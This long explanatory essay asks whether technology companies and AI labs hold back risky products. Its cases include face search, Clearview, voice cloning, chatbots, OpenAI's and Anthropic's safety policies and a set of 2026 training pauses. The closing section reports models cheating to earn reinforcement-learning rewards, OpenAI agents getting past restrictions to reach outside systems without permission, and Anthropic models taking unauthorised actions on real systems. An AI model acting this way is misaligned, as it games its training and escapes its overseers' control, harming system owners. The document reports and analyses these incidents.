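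Google gave up little money by holding back face search. Clearview AI, the startup that later built a face search engine, has a $9.2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In 2011, Google took in about that much revenue every two hours. A company of Google's size can easily drop one risky product, as the portfolio effect predicts.

### What Clearview did instead

Clearview launched its app in 2017. The company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The pictures and pages can reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

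Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview AI in January 2020, calls its facial-recognition app "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one" in Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). She says technology companies had all agreed not to build an app that could identify a stranger. *Book Review*, from C4DT, a digital-trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, quotes her view that Google and Facebook could have built the same tool but thought it too taboo.

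Clearview at first sold to private companies as well as the police. In 2022, to settle a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling database access to private businesses and individuals. It has since served only government agencies and their contractors, according to Judge Hamilton (2026) in *In re: Clearview AI*, a federal appeal ruling on a separate class action. Its government business is growing. US Customs and Border Protection signed up in February 2026 for access to more than 60 billion images, twice the number Harvard Gazette gave in 2023, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

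In the class action, Clearview was a clear example of a judgment-proof firm, one that cannot pay the damages it might owe. The Illinois law on biometric data allows at least $1,000 for each violation, so a million claimants could ask for $1 billion. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview, which Hamilton called "an undercapitalized start-up", could not make a large payment. "Clearview did not have anywhere near the cash to pay fair compensation," the plaintiffs' lawyer told Fortune (2024). The two sides later agreed on a payment equivalent to a 23 per cent stake in the company, so compensation for people whose faces were in the database would have depended on how well the company did. In July 2026 the appeal court rejected the settlement, but only because nobody had separately represented people outside the four states it favoured.

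Facebook faced the same Illinois law over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. It paid $650 million and shut the feature down in late 2021. Clearview, the poorer company, offered shares in itself and carried on. Facebook could also do without photo tagging, whereas Clearview has no other business. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview is contesting a 2022 fine from Britain's privacy regulator and argues that an order to delete data could put it out of business.

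Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since come close to reversing its decision. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found face-recognition code in Meta's smart-glasses app, which was on some 50 million phones. The code could turn faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures. It had been in the app since January, while Meta was saying publicly that it had made no final decision. Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's article and denied that the article was the reason, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

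### Three companies stop selling to the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition within days of each other. IBM stopped offering general face-recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using the face-matching feature of its Rekognition service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law governed the technology (Reuters, *Microsoft bans face-recognition sales to police as Big Tech take a stand*, 2020). According to Fortune (2020), researchers had found such software less accurate for women and people of colour, and activists feared that the police would use it to target Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

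Three other sellers, NEC, Clearview and a smaller firm called Ayonix, confirmed that they would keep supplying the police, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. A policy researcher at Georgetown University pointed out that little-known companies already held most police contracts. NEC is a Japanese electronics company founded in 1899, so startups were not simply replacing incumbents.

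The limits have lasted, which counts against the suspicion that they were only a gesture during the protests, but they are narrow:

- **Amazon** extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, and it still appears in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated in May 2026. It covers face matching by police departments in criminal investigations, except searches for missing people. When the FBI disclosed that it was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* that nothing in the disclosure broke the moratorium. It didn't answer directly when asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies at all.
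- **Microsoft** goes further. The April 2025 version of the code of conduct that Microsoft imposes on its AI customers forbids face recognition by or for any state or local police department in the United States. Anywhere in the world, it also forbids police from using body or dashboard cameras to identify people in real time.
- **IBM** won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. It said that this was consistent with its promise, which concerned general-purpose software.

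Microsoft's and Amazon's bans on police departments do not clearly cover federal agencies, which are among Clearview's main customers. Amazon's Rekognition compares faces within collections that the customer supplies, such as police mugshots, while Clearview searches pictures of people who have never had anything to do with the police. A department that replaced Rekognition with Clearview would have ended up with the more intrusive tool, though it is unclear how many did.

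### Images and voices

In May 2022 Google described Imagen, an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Google Research announced that it would not release the code or a public demonstration, partly because people might misuse them. The Decoder reported that Google wanted further safeguards first. Poor quality does not seem to explain the decision, since people in Google's own tests preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

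OpenAI, then still a startup, was also careful. It had released GPT-2, a text model, in stages in 2019, and after announcing DALL-E 2 in April it was letting testers in gradually. On 22 August the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download. Users could remove its filter against sexual images. Google had held back for three months when the public got this unrestricted alternative. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later, while Google waited until October 2023 to add image generation to its search engine.

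Imagen, a picture generator, barely threatened Google's search business, so the replacement effect can't explain much of the delay in releasing it. Concern about reputation probably can, and later events suggest that this concern was reasonable. In February 2024, Google had to stop its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse, and people mocked the company for weeks.

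Large firms did not delay public access to voice cloning by withholding their models. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a person from a three-second recording, but the company did not release it because of the risk of impersonation. That same month a startup called ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public. Within days, users made fake recordings of celebrities reading racist abuse, and ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers. Meta withheld its own model, Voicebox, in June 2023 for similar reasons. By then ElevenLabs had been selling cloned voices for months.

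In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in a faked version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account responsible. Two months later OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but gave it only to a small group of partners. A year later it still had not released the model to everyone. OpenAI was by then a famous company, so its caution over Voice Engine fits the usual argument that incumbents are careful because they have a lot to lose. Its caution over DALL-E 2 fits that argument less well.

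Microsoft took a middle course by selling synthetic voices with restrictions. Its code of conduct lets members of the public clone only their own voices. They must make new recordings rather than submit old ones, and read out a statement of consent that the software can check against the voice. These rules would have stopped the fake Biden call if its maker had used Microsoft's service. But he could use another company's, and investors valued one competitor, ElevenLabs, at $3.3 billion in January 2025.

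### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, its conversational language model, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted Google to offer it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left that year to found Character.AI, and Shazeer later said that large companies had too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, sixteen months after Google presented LaMDA, and ChatGPT followed at the end of November.

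Google's executives at first defended their caution, Gizmodo reported. Within two months, according to CNBC, Google was testing a search page that answered questions directly and had asked more employees to try its own rivals to ChatGPT. It had also told one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported, though a spokeswoman said Google was still testing its technology internally for safety.

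Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and after the mistake was reported, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March anyway, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an April interview that nobody in the field had solved the problem of chatbots making things up (quoted in Fortune's newsletter, Murray 2023). Bard had a button for checking its answers with an ordinary Google search.

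Google's main stated reason for waiting had been false answers, and it launched without fixing them. The stock market's reaction to one mistake shows that the reputational risk was real, but Google accepted that risk once a rival's popular product made waiting riskier than before. Incumbents behave this way when the preemption incentive outweighs their reasons to wait.

Microsoft offers a rough comparison for judging how much of Google's earlier delay was about protecting search. It was as old and as rich as Google and also had a reputation to protect, but search and news advertising brought in only about 6 per cent of its revenue in 2022, whereas search brought in 57 per cent of Alphabet's. Microsoft put a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, six weeks before Google opened Bard. When the chatbot began insulting users and told a journalist that it loved him, Microsoft shortened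 the conversations but kept the product. If concern for reputation fully explained Google's delay, Microsoft should have been about as cautious. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and could use its models, and because it too moved only after ChatGPT had shown that people would forgive mistakes.

Another possible explanation is that LaMDA was not good enough in 2021, since reviewers generally found Bard weaker than ChatGPT when it came out. Meta's experience suggests that the public was also harder on large companies. In November 2022, Meta withdrew a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints about invented facts. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, became very popular even though it also invented facts.

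Although Google lost the public's attention, its search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. By late 2025 its models were good enough that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" among his own staff. Google had the money and research talent to catch up after a late start, so its restraint looks less damaging in hindsight than it must have seemed in December 2022.

### Character.AI and its young users

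Character.AI let people talk to invented personalities, and many teenagers spent hours a day doing so. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. She and other families who later sued argued that the company had released a product it knew was dangerous for children.

Character.AI added protections for teenagers after the first lawsuit, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ban was a sacrifice for a business built on such conversations, but it came three years after the launch and only after the deaths and lawsuits. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

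Google was a defendant because in August 2024 it had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had rehired Shazeer and De Freitas. Google executives had refused to release a chatbot in 2021 partly to keep the company out of trouble, but three years later families were suing it over a chatbot that its former engineers had built at Character.AI.

### The substitution problem

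A firm that holds back a product prevents less harm than it appears to if another firm then sells a substitute to the same people. The outcome may even be worse than if the first firm had gone ahead, because the firm that steps in is often the one least worried about the harm.

| Held back | When | First comparable product open to customers | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face search | 2011 | Clearview, 2017 | About 6 years |
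| Amazon's face matching for police | June 2020 | Already on sale | None |
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 | Character.AI, September 2022 | 16 months |
| Google's Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 months |
| Microsoft's VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None |
| Meta's Voicebox | June 2023 | Already on sale | None |

These intervals are upper limits on the delay that restraint caused, since a product might have arrived late anyway. The startups mostly did not need the large firms' secrets. Google had published the transformer, the design behind both LaMDA and ChatGPT, which Shazeer helped invent, in 2017, and it also published the method behind Imagen. A company that withholds a product but publishes the research behind it helps competitors build that product. Restraint can also drive out the employees who most want to launch, as it did at Google, and they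 take their knowledge with them.

Whether holding back still does good depends on how long the delay lasts and how much more dangerous the replacement is. Suppose a careful firm's version of a product would do 10 units of harm a year and a careless firm's version 25. If the careful firm launches now and keeps the whole market, the harm over ten years is 100. If it holds back and the careless firm launches after three years, the harm is 7 × 25 = 175. Holding back does less harm only if the delay lasts more than six years.

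That assumes the careful firm would have kept the careless one out. If the careless firm would have entered at the same time anyway and taken half the market, the break-even delay falls to about four years and three months. Under the original assumptions, a two-year delay is enough to break even if lawmakers use it to pass rules that halve the harm the careless version does.

### Did the delay help anyway?

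Face search is the best case for restraint. If Google had put it on its home page in 2011, anybody could have identified a stranger on a train for free. Clearview's product arrived six years later and reached far fewer people than Google's would have. Clearview now serves only governments. PimEyes, a rival, lets anyone search for a face for about $30 a month, but its database held 2.8 billion faces, according to the Harvard Gazette, compared with Clearview's 30 billion. A less careful firm with few customers can do less total harm than a careful firm with a billion users, so the careless firm's 25 units in the example might be 5. In that case, holding back would be better however short the delay.

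The law also changed a little in those years. The European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018, soon after Clearview's launch, and European regulators have used them to fine the company. But the Illinois law that has done the most to restrict Clearview dates from 2008, so it did not result from Google's restraint. Face recognition also became much more accurate, which spares some people a wrongful arrest but makes it easier for a stalker to identify someone.

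Congress didn't use the time that the police moratoriums gave it. Amazon said in 2020 that a year might be enough for Congress to write suitable rules, but more than six years later there is still no federal law on police use of face recognition. Since other companies were already selling to the police, the main effect of the three firms' decisions may have been to make the technology less respectable, which could still matter to a city deciding whether to buy it.

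A short delay can be useful if the firm spends it learning, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's testers made about three million pictures in the months before Stable Diffusion appeared, and that only a small fraction broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI used what it saw to improve its filters before opening the service to everyone. Google learned much less from keeping Imagen inside the company, because its own researchers were unlikely to try what a bored or malicious stranger would. Google eventually let selected members of the public test a limited version of LaMDA, starting in August 2022, but ChatGPT arrived three months later.

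## Do AI startups founded for safety keep their promises to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both began by promising to put safety ahead of speed, and both held back early models when they had few customers. They also made bigger promises about how they would behave late in the race. As that stage came closer, OpenAI dropped one of these promises and made another depend on its rivals, while Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a narrower one. The promises still had some effect, because OpenAI did slow down in 2026 when its policy required it.

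### Why a startup might be more careful

The managers of an established firm inherit its purpose, customers and shareholders, but a startup's founders can choose a purpose before anyone invests. People who share that purpose then apply for jobs, and those hired may protest or leave if managers abandon it. The founders can also choose a legal form that limits what investors can demand.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a company that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that this cap removes the incentive to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated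 public purpose against shareholders' interests.

These protections can weaken as a company grows. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so the founders have to raise money from investors repeatedly. Employees who own shares gain from a high valuation, whatever their reasons for joining.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board had not given a safety reason, and many of the staff may simply have trusted Altman more than the board. But the directors had full legal power over the company and still could not enforce an unpopular decision. A board that ordered a costly pause might have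 the same trouble.

Staff who care about safety can also leave one at a time, which makes the remaining workforce less cautious. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### What OpenAI promised

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. The company feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

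Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August 2019 two graduate students released their own model of the same size, built with about $50,000 worth of computing, so by November OpenAI was withholding little that wasn't already public. OpenAI had done what it said it would, but it had no product to sell that year, so it lost very little by waiting nine months.

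OpenAI had made a much more demanding promise a year earlier, in its charter of April 2018. It worried that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

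OpenAI reserved the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. Its charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, which committed the company to keeping up with rivals it might later have to help. OpenAI never announced that any rival had met the conditions.

OpenAI's principles of April 2026 leave out the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman gave a possible reason on his blog that month. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and wanted to share the technology widely so that nobody would hold the ring. That is an argument for having several strong developers, whereas under the charter OpenAI would have used its staff and computers to help one. The new view may be right, but it also frees OpenAI from having to help a safer company that pulls ahead.

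In October 2025, OpenAI also turned its business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the cap on investors' returns. It had described the cap as a protection against reckless deployment. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can still halt a release.

OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. An earlier version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the deletion to the company's restructuring. The wording matters less than the profit cap, since a mission statement alone rarely stops a launch.

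### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before OpenAI can release it or, in the most serious cases, continue developing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

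The clause again reflects the substitution problem, since people could get the same dangerous help from a competitor. But it also lets the least careful company in the race lower the standard for the others. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly dropping a requirement to test some modified versions of its models in the same revision.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception. In summer 2026 it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the work as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had already withdrawn its own comparable promise, which gave OpenAI an excuse to use the exception.

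### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and was now deploying it because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. It launched Claude on 14 March, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT and one week before Google opened Bard.

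Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution than Google's, because Anthropic had no search business to protect. By waiting, it may also have lost the fame that went to ChatGPT, though nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would be. However, Anthropic published its reason only afterwards, and a company barely a year old may not have been ready to serve millions of people anyway. Like Google, it also released its chatbot a few months after a rival had opened the market.

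### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research centre GovAI, recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

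Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later.

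Anthropic mostly followed the procedures it had set. Anthropic admitted in 2024 to some small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. Its changes to the rules are more worrying, because some came just as its models approached a threshold:

- On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.
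- On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later a new version of the policy removed that threshold.

The timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the thresholds to avoid the consequences, because a badly designed rule may look fine until a model gets close to it. But according to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's own arguments for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A company that decides when its own costly promise applies will always have this conflict of interest.

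### Delay only with a "significant lead"

The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations:

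| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors have or will soon have such models, and all of them can make that argument | Delay until its own safety matches theirs |
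| Competitors have or will soon have such models, and at least one of them cannot make that argument | None |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first case, Anthropic says it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't mention a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and none of its promises covers one.

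Even the promise to delay when ahead is narrow, because it covers only "highly capable" models. That originally meant models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. By July the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covered models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. Clear evidence about competitors will also be hard to get because much of their progress is hidden, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it still has a lead.

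The promise fits the theoretical result that a leader's advantage lets it pause while a follower catches up. It also fits Google's decision to give up AutoPilot when no competitor was close.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the revision showed that Anthropic had given in like the other labs. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He blamed the companies for stalling laws that could have made their voluntary promises binding on all of them.

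Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn far more attention than admitting in a published report that the risk is high. They later came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and they had never thought a pause was very likely. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

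Their argument defends the revision well, but accepting it means accepting that the original promise was not credible. Many people had read the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free, as any company is, to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

A Californian law, SB 53, may make AI companies more likely to keep future safety promises. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines for breaking the commitments in them, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. But fines also make companies more reluctant to promise anything ambitious. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so it is uncertain how far the law applies to its voluntary policy.

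### Amodei's "race to the top"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company should race even if it can't realistically pause alone, because its presence makes other companies safer. He calls this process a race to the top, by which he does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a careful company can publish safety techniques that others adopt, attract talented people whom competitors then try to win back with similar practices, and inform the public about risks to help governments supervise the industry better. If this works, total risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

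There is good evidence that companies copy each other. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 followed a policy of this type. But publishing a framework requires far less sacrifice than delaying a model. Companies can also copy each other just as easily when one weakens its promises, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to do so.

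The argument about talent relies mainly on Amodei's experience. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because many researchers also want to work on the most capable models.

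Customers sometimes reward principles too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days its app was at the top of Apple's download charts, Axios reported. But hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, even though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

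Public information about Anthropic has improved, but the company sets its own safety goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to remove from its published risk reports. Since April 2026, the trust that appoints most of its directors has been able to ask for outside reviews of those reports.

The argument is weakest on speed. Amodei admits that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader can do more to raise the others' standards, but also that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company well behind the frontier would hurry its competitors less, but they would also have less reason to copy it.

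Whether the good effect outweighs the bad one depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose each extra year of preparation cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and Anthropic's presence brings the dangerous technology forward by two years. Its influence on other companies would then have to cut the chance by more than 4 points for Anthropic to reduce the risk overall. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding a competitor brings AGI closer and makes it more dangerous, but the model leaves out the possibility that one firm sets an example for another.

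Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and the chatbot it did not release in 2022 is a plausible example. But its plans suggest that it is unlikely to keep doing so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

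*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the shares began trading in November 2026, makes the same complaint. It accuses Anthropic of warning that such AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, which led the campaign, reports in its newsletter that more than 1,000 people have signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The word "quietly" is unfair to the 2026 revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The signatories disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. They include Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting to speed it up.

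### Who controls a delay at Anthropic?

A public company that holds back its main product can expect trouble from its shareholders. Anthropic designed its share offering so that they could do little about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Effect on a costly delay |
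|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | At most 49.9% between them | Outside shareholders cannot vote to end it |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything | Protects a delay that the founders want |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | Could support a delay that the founders oppose |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | Depends on what the employees want |
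| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Partners cannot vote to end it |

The founders keep their 50.1 per cent of the vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. They lose the 50.1 per cent once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

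Anthropic's legal form also protects a delay from lawsuits. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors who lost money because of a pause would therefore find it hard to argue that the board had broken its duty by considering safety.

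These rules protect a delay well if the founders choose it, but they do much less to force one on the founders. Only the trust could force a delay, and it would have to do so by replacing directors, because it cannot order a pause itself. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the directors it appointed have formed a majority of the board since April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

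The board can also resist the trust in some cases, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on TechCrunch's reporting. If the trust nominates one particular director of its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees with a lot of money in Anthropic shares might not vote for a long pause, and the threat by OpenAI employees to leave in 2023 shows how much influence employees can have even without a vote.

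The trustees' backgrounds matter too, because their influence will grow if the founders leave. They are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may be good at noticing when managers break a rule, but less able to tell whether a model is safe.

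A delay is expensive for a company whatever classes of shares it issues. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed itself to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than three times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand, so Anthropic depends on revenue that a long delay would put at risk. Even shareholders who cannot vote can sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

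Eleven days after going public, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Six weeks is short, though, and the founders have not yet had to use their control of the company to protect a delay that investors strongly opposed.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

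Elon Musk also gave safety as a reason for founding an AI company. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering xAI, he signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. The company's stated aim was to understand the universe, and Musk argued that a very curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting.

xAI has shown less restraint than OpenAI or Anthropic. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework and published one in August. In between, it released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish, and researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for this. xAI had started as a benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but gave up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. A legal form that protects a company's purpose helps only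 as long as the people in control want to keep it.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board that dismissed Altman, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company planned to build only a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until it had done so, so that commercial pressure would not affect its work. Investors valued it at $32 billion within a year, although it had no revenue.

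Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it avoids some of the pressures that changed OpenAI and Anthropic, such as customers waiting for the next model and disappointing quarterly sales. But it did not promise to go slowly. Its founding statement said it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The lack of a product doesn't show that the company is holding anything back, and because it works in private, outsiders can't check whether it has ever delayed anything for safety. It also has only one project, like the small drug companies that were reluctant to abandon a failing drug.

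In November 2025 Sutskever said he was reconsidering the plan to release nothing, partly because superintelligence might take a long time to build and partly because he had come to think the public needed to see powerful AI in use.

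## Which AI developers slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their work for safety in 2026. Neither stopped developing AI, and most of the pauses and delays of known length lasted between two weeks and two months. Other developers' models also ran late, but the known causes were weak performance and unsuitable chips.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the holds affected one of two training stages, pretraining or reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model first learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by cheating on a test. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced some of their models' misbehaviour to reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic pauses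 some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got past the company's restrictions and reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic's summer pause followed security tests in which its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

| Date and firm | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Trigger | Cost |
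|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training undone | Remove bad habits | Signs of cheating for rewards | Three days' work |
| April, Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month | Find and repair faulty tasks | New tasks arrived faster than staff could check them | Over 10% of tasks withdrawn until fixed |
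| April, Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | About two months, until a similar model went on sale | Give defenders a head start | The model's hacking ability | Sales to most customers |
| August, Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Improve containment and monitoring | Unauthorised actions in tests | Slower training, amount undisclosed |
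| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Let safeguards catch up | The July incident and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays" to research |
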